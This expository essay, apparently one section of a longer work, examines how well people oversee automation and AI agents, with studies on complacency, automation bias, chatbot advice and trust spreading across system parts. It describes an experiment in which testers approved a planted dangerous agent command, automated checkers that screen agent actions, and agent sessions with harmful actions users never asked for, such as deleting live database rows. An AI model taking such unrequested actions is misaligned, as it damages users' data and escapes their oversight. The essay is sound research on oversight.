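Suppose a developer can check a command before it runs. Let p be the chance that the command is wrong, h the chance that her check finds the error if there is one, L the loss she avoids by finding it, and c the cost of checking. If she doesn't check, the expected loss is pL. If she does, she pays c and still suffers the loss when her check misses an error, so the expected cost is c + p(1 − h)L. Checking pays when

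c + p(1 − h)L < pL, which simplifies to p × h × L > c.

Suppose a developer spends $2 worth of her time checking each command an agent proposes, a check catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error costs $5,000. A check then saves $4 on average if one command in 1,000 is wrong, but only 80 cents if one in 5,000 is. The break-even point is one error in 2,000 commands, so by this rule she is right to stop checking when the agent improves from the first error rate to the second.

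But she needs good evidence that it has improved. To be 95% sure that the error rate is below one in 2,000, she would have to see about 6,000 commands in a row that she knows were correct. The loss from an error also varies by command. At one error in 5,000, she should still check a command that could do $50,000 of damage, because the check saves $8 on average.

Skimming can be the best choice. Suppose a skim costs 20 cents and finds 30% of errors. At one error in 5,000, it saves 30 cents on average, so it is worth doing even though the full check isn't. At one in 1,000, the full check is better, with a net gain of $2 compared with $1.30 for the skim. Each check is also worth less if people get worse at spotting errors when errors are rare. If h, the share of errors the full check catches, falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the break-even error rate for that check rises to one in 1,000.

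The answer changes when the reviewer bears the cost of checking (c) and someone else bears the loss from an error (L). Suppose an error costs the company $5,000 but causes the developer only $100 worth of trouble. If one command in 1,000 is wrong, each check takes $2 of her time and saves the company $4 on average, but saves her only 8 cents. Considering only her own costs, she should check only if more than one command in 40 is wrong. When the error rate is between one in 2,000 and one in 40, checking is worthwhile for the company but not for her, and sharing responsibility with another checker could weaken her reasons further. Employers can create the opposite problem if they punish every missed error and pay for unlimited checking time, because a reviewer then has reason to check far more than the errors justify.

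Nobody supposes that people do this arithmetic at each prompt. In a related economic model, from Mackowiak and Wiederholt's *Inattention to Rare Events* (2011), people can process only so much information when they plan for different situations, so they tend to be unprepared for one that is improbable and calls for an action unrelated to what they normally do. Both conditions hold for an overseer who approves commands all day and must suddenly stop a bad one.

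### What counts as complacency?

Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 to how researchers used the word "complacency". Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes their complaint that calling operators complacent blames them for missing signals when poor system design may be at fault. They wanted researchers to compare how operators divide their attention against a stated optimum, because someone with several things to watch will miss some failures even if she divides her attention as well as possible.

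Under the single-reviewer rule, a missed error is not enough to show complacency. Suppose two developers each skip a $2 check and let through an error that costs $5,000. The first developer's agent is wrong once in 5,000 commands, so skipping a check loses $1 on average. The second developer's agent is wrong once in 1,000, so skipping a check loses $5 on average. The two mistakes look identical afterwards, but only the second developer checked less than she should have.

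The rule is harder to apply to the 1993 experiment because the researchers did not specify how much a missed fault or poor work with the joystick mattered, but the groups can still be compared. The constant program that was 56.25% reliable missed seven faults per block, while the variable program missed an average of four and a half. People with the constant program therefore had more to gain from looking at the gauges, yet they caught a smaller share of the failures. If both groups cared equally about missed faults and were equally able to spot them, at least one group looked at the gauges less often than it should have. This is some evidence of real complacency, though it does not show how much monitoring would have been right.

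*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assumed values for the missing costs and applied them to earlier data. In its model, the best pattern of looking is the same however reliable the automation is. People with constant, highly reliable automation incurred greater costs by departing from that pattern, as the complacency account would predict. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it worse. Under the single-reviewer rule, by contrast, higher reliability reduces the value of a look, so whether someone counts as complacent depends partly on the researcher's choice of model.

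Aerossurance also reports that the safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones proposed dropping the label and asking whether people failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and accepted it. In terms of the rule, someone who failed to perceive the risk has underestimated p and needs better information about the error rate. Someone who accepted it thinks that L is small or that somebody else will bear it, and needs a different incentive. British rail investigators found an example of people failing to perceive a risk in 2015, when track workers near Doncaster had a near miss with a train. They had walked back along the open line once without trouble and assumed they could do it again after lunch.

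### What happens when the aid is wrong?

Manzey and colleagues tested 56 students to see whether people cope worse with a failure when the automation does more of the work. One group had an aid that only named faults in a life-support system. A second group's aid also listed the steps for dealing with each fault, and a third group's aid carried out those steps once the student confirmed. A fourth group had no aid. The researchers warned the students with an aid to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed the next one.

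When the diagnostic aid was right, students who had it diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, while those who worked by hand got 91% right. The most automated version was also the fastest, at 21 seconds per fault compared with 28 for the other two versions. But when the aid misdiagnosed a fault, 18 of the 42 students who had it accepted the wrong diagnosis, while only one of the 14 students without an aid got that fault wrong.

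Of the students using the simplest aid, 43% followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 50% using the middle one and 36% using the most automated. Each group had 14 students, so these differences mean little. But an earlier study of pilots flying in icy conditions found that inaccurate information did more harm when the aid also recommended a response, so the evidence on this point is mixed.

The degree of automation did affect how people checked. To confirm the most complicated diagnoses, students had to try out control actions as well as read gauges, and those with the most automated aid tended to skip the actions. They therefore cut back on checking where the rule's c was highest. When the aid was taken away for the last block, they kept the oxygen level slightly less steady than they had at the start, while the students who had carried out the repairs themselves had improved with practice.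 Their ability to diagnose faults did not decline, so the loss was confined to the work the aid had done for them.

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, so more checking would not have helped them. They spent no longer on each reading than usual, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't fit the diagnosis. In a second experiment, the simulation stopped right after the decision, and the 88 students had to report what they had seen. Five of the 11 who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the necessary readings, but four of those five could not report them correctly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when the flow had been much lower.

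People who look at something without taking it in spend as much time as a real check would take, but catch almost no errors. An employer who logs which files a reviewer opened would count such checks as properly done.

### After the first failure

The second experiment also tested how an early failure affects trust. Half the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start, and everyone saw one at the end. The early failure sharply reduced trust, which was still lower after five correct diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one. A second failure lowered trust again, but by less than the first.

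The early failure also made people more careful. In the longer sessions, students who had seen one checked 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. Across all the sessions, two of the 44 students with an early failure followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 without. The numbers are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. All the students had heard that the aid could be wrong, so experiencing a failure seems to have made them more careful than the warning alone did.

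People's stated trust slowly recovered as the aid kept working, but they still checked the aid nearly every time, so stated trust was again a poor guide to behaviour.

In the constant condition of the 1993 experiment, the automation failed in every ten-minute block, but people did not become careful, probably because they did not notice most of the failures. A gauge fault they missed disappeared, whereas in the life-support simulation a wrong repair left the warning light red, so a student who had trusted a bad diagnosis soon found out. If this explanation is right, a failure restores checking only when the person learns of it. The life-support sessions lasted at most a few hours, so we can't tell from them whether one bad diagnosis would keep a reviewer careful for months.

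## How often do people catch the mistakes of current AI systems?

The life-support students saw one or two wrong diagnoses in a few hours. A coding agent may ask for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how well people check such requests.

### One dangerous command

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers used the agent in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command could not run because only the text on the screen had changed.

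Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the dangerous command. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands and missed only six that a tester caught. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The checker did equally well throughout.

The sample is large enough that chance could move the 13.6% by only about two points either way, but it is less clear how well the figure describes developers at work. Reading each prompt took the testers time, and approving a bad command did them no harm, so by the rule in the last section they had little reason to check. A developer has more reason, because her own files are at risk, and she also knows what she asked for. When Anthropic examined the checker's misses in March, it found that the checker had usually detected the danger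 but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. A developer can judge consent better than a tester working in someone else's project, but the test used commands that anyone would call dangerous, which can be caught without that judgment. The comparison therefore probably favours the checker. On the other hand, the testers' rate could also be too high, because people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care and obvious dangers are easier to spot than subtle ones.

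Because each tester saw only one planted command, the experiment can't show how detection varied between people. One tester in seven may have read everything, or everyone may have read about one prompt in seven. Looking for careful reviewers would help an employer only in the first case. Having one command per tester also means that the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between groups of testers, and those who got through 50 prompts may include more of the fast clickers. The post also doesn't report how often testers blocked harmless commands, so readers can't calculate their sensitivity.

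Anthropic sells the agent and published these results in the post announcing that the checker would become the default, so it had an interest in a low score for human review. But the gap is so large that even if developers at work caught four times as many of these commands as the testers did, they would catch 54%, still far below 89%.

The company also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. Among sessions with the automated checker, 2.4% did. Developers had not been randomly assigned to a mode, however. If people doing riskier work prefer to approve commands themselves, manual sessions would contain more harm even if manual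 review were as good as the automated checker.

### How developers supervise their own agents

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. Neither figure includes commands for which users had turned the prompts off. Anthropic reports that by June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to allow almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

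Users reject 39% of plans, but a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that the user caught a mistake. Nobody knows how many of the 61% that users accept are bad.

Experienced users of AI agents approve less by hand but interrupt more often, according to a February 2026 Anthropic report covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Over the same range, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to letting the agent work and intervening when something goes wrong. It cautions that the agent asks for approval by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may just be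 users adjusting the settings to their taste (reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026).

The interruptions suggest that experienced users are still paying attention, but they don't show how many mistakes those users catch or whether they catch them in time. Users also have more to interrupt when an agent runs without approval prompts. People who have completed 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

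The change of strategy also removes one of the developer's advantages over Bainbridge's plant operator. The agent no longer stops to wait for her answer, so she has to notice a mistake herself as it happens.

### When a chatbot supplies the answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Its three experiments, with 1,372 people, used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind and the right one takes some thought. Most participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short, confident explanation.

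In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory. Those with a chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people with one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People with a chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

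The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, but it includes puzzles for which people never opened the chat, so the drop was probably about twice as large when they did.

In the second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate, but there was no reliable sign that it changed how well they separated right advice from wrong. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They still followed more than half of the wrong answers they had asked for, but they rejected 42.3% of them, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed right answers slightly more often. Their d′, which measures how well they separated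 right advice from wrong, was about 1.2, against 0.3 for the control group, so they had not just become more suspicious of everything. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, but the result fits the earlier evidence that people become careful once they find out about a failure.

People who said they trusted AI were much more likely to follow its wrong answers, whereas the army aviators' trust ratings did not predict their reliance. However, Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so some participants may have reported high trust because they had just relied on the chatbot.

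Those participants had to give an answer, but a reviewer who cannot judge an output should be able to say so and hold it back or ask a colleague. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) examines how AI advice affects people's use of that option. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that the language model they used almost always got wrong.

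In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the questions when they had no AI and 3% when they could consult it. In another, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Across the experiments that recorded accuracy, people who had no money at stake got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it.

The fourth of the five experiments also tested whether money would help. Some of its 843 participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. They saw a reminder of these payoffs with every question.

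| | No AI, unpaid | AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Right | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Wrong | 40% | 87% | 32% | 76% |

Under these terms, answering makes money on average only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. Paid participants with AI lost an average of 6 cents per question, while those without it lost half a cent. The researchers had predicted that, with AI available, money would do less to make people decline to answer, but they found no reliable difference. In a further experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and unpaid participants still almost never declined.

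The participants didn't know that the AI's advice was wrong, so relying on it may have been sensible, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that wrong advice rules out sensible delegation to a reliable tool. If an assistant has answered someone's film questions well before, it is reasonable to ask it another, and the stronger models that the researchers tried often got most of the six questions right. The participants lacked functional specificity, in that they did not see that this kind of question was beyond this model. The clearest sign of harm is that people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. It is untested whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent if the AI were usually right.

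### Physicians and faulty advice

Physicians can use their professional knowledge to recognise a wrong answer, and some now have training in AI as well. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the physicians and put errors into three of the six for the other half. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

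The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases. The group whose advice included errors scored 73.3% and put the right diagnosis first in 76.1%. Only half of that group's cases contained an error, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the errors lowered the rate of correct first-choice diagnoses by about 29 percentage points in the cases that contained them. Both groups had AI, so the trial can't show whether faulty advice is worse than none. It also can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it.

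Bad AI advice may harm beginners more than good advice helps them. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study of 111 medical students, found that misleading AI explanations lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians, almost all past their residency, each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its cited sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. On Schemmer and colleagues' two measures, physicians whose first answer was wrong switched to right advice 64.3% of the time, and those whose first answer was right kept it against wrong advice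 64.6% of the time. These rates give a d′ of about 0.7, which is better than the 0.23 at best for the people judging hotel reviews.

The citations seemed to make a large difference. Physicians who had been right and then saw a wrong answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of its sources supported it, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the sources themselves after reading the answer. Those who already found the answer convincing may have been readier to see support for it, although they were told to judge the answer and its sources separately.

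### Ignoring good advice

The dermatology study also shows how much accuracy people lose by rejecting good advice. In 171 decisions the physicians were initially wrong and the assistant was right, and in 61 of these the physicians did not adopt the right answer. In only 48 decisions were the physicians initially right and the assistant wrong, and they gave up the right answer in 17 of these. Underreliance left more than three times as many wrong answers as overreliance because the assistant was usually right when the two disagreed, even though the rates of the two errors were almost the same.

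*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises an earlier trial, from 2024, that had a similar result. Fifty physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored a median of 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may have ignored good answers from the model, and others may never have obtained them because they had to decide what to ask.

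Physicians have since made better use of AI. *AI Consilium* (2026), a study of AI second opinions, describes a 2026 randomised trial in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave its opinion before or after theirs. But physicians using AI did not do measurably better than the AI alone.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online experiment in which people judged whether statements were true after seeing an AI's estimate of the probability. In an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Moehring said that when the AI was very confident, people did worse than if they had copied its answer, and that they sometimes overrode it even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true.

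People may underuse such an estimate because they underestimate the AI's accuracy, which the researchers call AI neglect, or because they overestimate the accuracy of their own information. In the fact-checking experiment, overconfidence in their own information explained more of the underuse. People also put in less effort when the AI was confident. So the same people can check less and still follow the AI too little, and an employer who sees them overrule it can't assume they checked carefully first.

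The second study, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues' *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), tested professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI alone outperformed about three quarters of them, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though the radiologists moved their assessments towards the AI's. Their accuracy rose when the AI's predictions were confident, especially that nothing was wrong, and fell when the predictions were uncertain.

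Here the main cause was AI neglect, but the radiologists also made the mistake of treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a disease is present in 10% of patients, so the odds are 1 to 9, and a radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as likely in patients with the disease as in those without it. The odds become 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. If an AI reports evidence of the same strength from a separate test, the odds rise to 16 to 9, or 64%. But if the AI's prediction is based only on the same shadow, the probability is still 31%, because raising it to 64% would count the shadow twice.

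These results apply to AI systems that give a probability, because researchers can compare how people used it with the best possible use of the information. Moehring points out that a chatbot's written answers have no such natural benchmark, so it is harder to say exactly how much weight a person should have given them.

### What recurs across fields

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants in medicine, finance, national security, public administration and other fields. The review shows what increases or reduces overreliance, but it can't show whether overreliance is more common than underreliance because it included only studies of automation bias or overreliance.

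Expertise reduces overreliance but doesn't remove it. In a 2018 study, wrong automatic readings of electrocardiograms cut cardiology fellows' accuracy from 85% to 42% and other physicians' accuracy from 86% to 27%. In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists read mammograms with a supposed AI product. When it suggested the wrong category, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the product was simulated and that its first ten suggestions were made correct to establish its credibility.

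Experience also helped with only one kind of mistake. The less experienced radiologists were more likely to accept a category that was too high, but errors of omission were about equally common in all the groups. Another experiment in the review found that people had more trouble noticing a target the AI had missed than a false alarm. This supports Williams's point that an invented citation in a legal draft is easier to find than a missing precedent.

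Knowing a little about AI may be worse than knowing nothing. In one of the larger studies, people with minimal knowledge tended to avoid AI advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those with extensive knowledge relied on it in the most balanced way. A 20-hour course could leave physicians in the moderate group, though the trial in Pakistan did not test this.

In a study of hiring decisions, people who examined the AI's recommendations more closely decided more accurately. A warning that the AI could be wrong made them check more, but stressing their responsibility for the decision did not. Explanations often failed to help people reject wrong advice.

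Most of these experiments contain far more errors than real work does. The AI was wrong in 12 of the last 40 mammograms, about half of the reasoning puzzles and nearly all the film questions. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to normal supervision, and they had the lowest detection rate. The low-prevalence effect would predict this result, but the tasks differ too much to attribute it to rarity alone.

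Three of the studies in the review found no automation bias. Their participants followed the AI selectively, when it agreed with what they already believed. In one, people deciding whether to end teachers' contracts were more willing to act on a low score from an algorithm when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name. Selective agreement could produce both overreliance and underreliance in the same person, who accepts wrong advice that fits her view and rejects correct advice that contradicts it. The chatbot's wrong answers to the reasoning puzzles were the ones that people found tempting anyway. Selective agreement may have contributed to those results too, which would mean that reviewers are least likely to catch the mistakes they would have made themselves.

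## Does trust in one part of a system spread to the other parts?

Most of the experiments so far gave people one machine to judge, but overseers often deal with several at once. A developer may have a coding agent, an automated checker and a set of tests that runs after every change. If the checker blocks a harmless command, she may trust the tests as much as before or start to doubt them too.

Psychologists distinguish component-specific trust, in which a person judges each part of a system separately, from system-wide trust, in which a person judges the parts as a unit. Suppose one aid is right 70% of the time and the aid next to it is always right. A person with component-specific trust expects 70% accuracy from the first and 100% from the second. A person with fully system-wide trust expects the average, 85%, from both. People often fall in between, and researchers generally count any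 loss of trust in the perfect aid as system-wide trust. In Lee and See's terms, people who show this loss lack functional specificity.

The earliest experiments found that trust was component-specific. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems. They could control each subsystem by hand or leave it to automation, and one subsystem sometimes failed to act. According to Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, people's trust in one subsystem could change without affecting their trust in the others.

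### Two, four and eight gauges

Later experiments mostly found the opposite. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 participants tracked a moving target in a simulated drone flight while watching two gauges for faults. Each gauge had an automated aid that was 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, and participants could follow or ignore it. They combined their experience of both aids into one estimate for the whole system, so a faulty aid lowered their trust in a perfect one.

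With only two gauges, one faulty aid made up half the system, and the tracking task left people less attention for telling the aids apart. Rice and Geels therefore dropped the tracking task in 2010 and used four gauges, with three perfect aids for each faulty one. Their faulty aids missed real faults instead of raising false alarms. The distrust still spread, as Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) report in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*

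*Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* (Winter, Rice and Reid) reports that even participants who received accurate, detailed information about each aid's reliability showed this effect, so not knowing which aids were perfect may not fully explain the distrust in the four-gauge experiment. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) also used four gauges, with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback improved people's overall performance, but how often they agreed with each aid showed that their trust was still largely system-wide.

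*Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) describes an experiment with eight gauges, in which one aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. The unreliable aid raised false alarms for some participants and missed faults for others. Both kinds of error made people depend less on the perfect aids, but false alarms had the larger effect.

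This was true of two behaviours that the psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguishes. Compliance is acting when an alarm sounds. Reliance, in a narrower sense than Lee and See's, is leaving a gauge alone while its alarm is silent. In the experiment, false alarms from one aid reduced both behaviours towards the other seven more than misses did, although one might expect false alarms to reduce only compliance and misses only reliance. This may be because false alarms are harder to overlook than misses.

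Surprisingly, the effect still appeared with eight gauges. If people simply averaged the aids' reliability, one 70% reliable aid would lower their trust in a perfect one by 15 points in a system of two, but by less than 4 points in a system of eight. Either the effect shrank but remained detectable, or people gave the faulty aid more weight than its share of the system. Comparing the three experiments can't settle which happened, because they also differed in the type of error and in the other work people had to do.

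Distrust also spreads among components that do more than watch gauges. In *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) had people supervise four simulated drones that classified targets as friendly or enemy. When one drone was inaccurate, people trusted it least, but they also rated the three perfect drones as less trustworthy, even though they saw how well each drone was doing. They also checked the drones' classifications more often, spent longer on each check and made more mistakes. In a 2018 experiment, Kluck and colleagues gave the drones different colours, sizes and wing shapes, but distrust still spread.

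### The oxygen-mask scenarios

Passengers have less information about a machine's parts than operators do. Winter and colleagues asked 98 Europeans to imagine a four-hour flight. Some read that the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and that the pilot announced that the automation controlling them had failed. Everyone then rated their trust in that automation and in the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video screens, from −3 (extreme distrust) to +3 (extreme trust). Those who read about the failure gave lower ratings, and in most cases trust in the other devices fell nearly as much as trust in the mask automation.

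Rice and colleagues found the same spread of distrust among 94 Americans, and again among 120 who imagined a rental car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full. The second group also lost trust in the car's cruise control, backup camera, power steering and antilock brakes. In both studies, people who reported strong negative feelings when automation fails tended to lose more trust in the working devices. This trait accounted for about a fifth of the variation in lost trust. Age, gender, income and education did not help predict the loss, but each analysis covered only 50 or 60 people and tested at least a dozen possible predictors, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Participants reported their feelings about failure after rating the devices, so they may have been describing the reaction they had just had.

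The distrust also extended to people. Mehta and Rice, in *System Wide Trust*, gave the oxygen-mask scenario to 392 people in the United States and India. Those who read about the failure gave lower ratings to the pilot, co-pilot, flight attendants, maintenance manager and the airline's chief executive. In both countries, emotion seemed to explain part of the effect, although the American ratings were more extreme.

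These studies measured ratings rather than behaviour. Participants imagined being passengers, who can't take over from the autopilot or inspect the landing gear, and stated trust predicts behaviour poorly even when people have a choice. Rice and colleagues acknowledge that trained pilots might respond differently, and that people may not act as they say they would. The gauge and drone experiments are better evidence on both points, because participants learned from experience and the researchers recorded what they did.

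The passengers probably didn't make a mistake, either. Winter and colleagues call it somewhat illogical to assume that the masks have anything to do with the other devices, but one company maintains them all. Suppose one airline in ten neglects maintenance, and masks are five times as likely to drop accidentally on its planes. When the masks drop, the probability that a passenger is on a neglected plane rises from 10% to about 36%. She then has good reason to worry about the landing gear and to think less of the maintenance manager, but less reason to doubt the flight attendants.

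By contrast, one gauge aid's errors were not evidence about the other aids. Some participants knew exactly how reliable each aid was, so they were wrong to distrust the perfect ones. Whether an overseer should trust other components less after one fails depends on whether they can fail for the same reason. If one language model writes a program and the tests for it, a serious mistake in the program is a reason to doubt the tests. But if a digital signature check fails because someone's key has expired, the overseer should not trust a proof about memory errors any less.

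Robot swarms are a harder case, because each robot adjusts its movements to its nearest neighbours and one bad robot can disrupt the rest. Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024) found in *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* that people were less willing to rely on a swarm when more of its robots were degraded, even after the analysis controlled for how many targets the swarm found. People also judged the more degraded swarms to be worse at finding targets. Lopez and colleagues note that designers may sometimes want system-wide trust. If a processing plant is safe only when every subsystem works, an operator is right to stop using all of them after one fails.

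### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues tried different voices, since different colours and wing shapes had not stopped distrust of one drone from spreading to others. They had 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or by delegating each room to a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for all four rooms, and the other half had a separate assistant for each room, each with a different name and voice. Every room worked perfectly for 12 trials. Then the living room's reliability fell to 60% for 48 trials, while the other rooms stayed perfect. After each delegated task, the assistant reported whether it had succeeded.

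The students rated their trust in the automation for each room from 0 to 100, once after the first 12 trials and once at the end.

| Average trust | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (60% reliable at the end) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

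With four voices, trust fell only in the living room, as Lopez and colleagues had predicted. With one voice, trust also changed in the other rooms, where it rose. The researchers count this as system-wide trust because the fault in one room seemed to affect ratings of the others. But under the definition used in the gauge experiments, system-wide trust should have lowered those ratings.

Lopez and colleagues suggest that a good component may look better next to a bad one, an effect they trace to Ross's *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (2008). They also consider a simpler explanation, that the students with one voice were learning how good the three rooms were, but think it less likely because those rooms' reliability never changed. This objection is weak because trust should rise as evidence accumulates, even if reliability stays the same. The students delegated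 each room in only about a third of the first 12 trials, so they had seen roughly four successes per room when they gave their first ratings. By the formula for seeded errors, four successes in a row rule out only error rates above about 53%.

If learning is the explanation, it is unclear why trust did not rise at all among the students who heard four voices. By the end, they had seen around 20 successes from each perfect assistant. Perhaps a single assistant that admits its failures in the living room becomes more believable when it reports success in the kitchen, while one that has only ever reported success does not. The experiment didn't test this.

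Either way, the results don't show that separate voices improve calibration. At the end, the students with one voice rated the perfect rooms 44 points above the living room on average, and those with four voices rated them 18 points above it. The difference in reliability was 40 points. The trust gaps are only roughly comparable to the reliability gap, because a trust rating is not an estimate of reliability. But the group with one voice clearly distinguished more sharply between good and bad rooms. In Lee and See's terms, its trust had higher resolution.

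The number of voices had no reliable effect on what the students did. Across both groups, after the living room became faulty, students delegated it less often and the other rooms more often.

The light-setting task was also easy, with no time limit and no penalty for errors. Lopez and colleagues note that the experiments that found distrust spreading often involved time pressure, a difficult main task or a second task. People that busy may only be able to decide whether to use the automation as a whole. Experience may also matter. Only three of the studies Lopez and colleagues discuss lasted several days, and those three are among the few that found component-specific trust. A developer who has used the same checker and tests for a year may therefore be better at judging how far to trust each one than a student is after an hour.

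### Does trust spread from a strong component to a weak one?

If people average their trust across a system's aids, they should trust the more accurate aids too little and the less accurate ones too much. For example, they would expect 85% accuracy from both a perfect aid and one that is 70% accurate. Suppose each aid in a system makes 100 reports, the faulty aid gets 30 of them wrong, and a developer has time to check 30 reports in total. If she averages completely, she trusts every aid equally and checks reports at random.

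| Number of aids | Trust in every aid | Distrust of each perfect aid | Overtrust of the faulty aid | Errors found by checking at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 15 points | 15 points | 4.5 |
| 4 | 92.5% | 7.5 points | 22.5 points | 2.3 |
| 8 | 96.3% | 3.8 points | 26.3 points | 1.1 |

If she checked only the faulty aid's reports, she would find nine errors on average, however many aids there were. Complete averaging does less harm to trust in the reliable parts as a system gains more of them, but it makes the weak part more dangerous.

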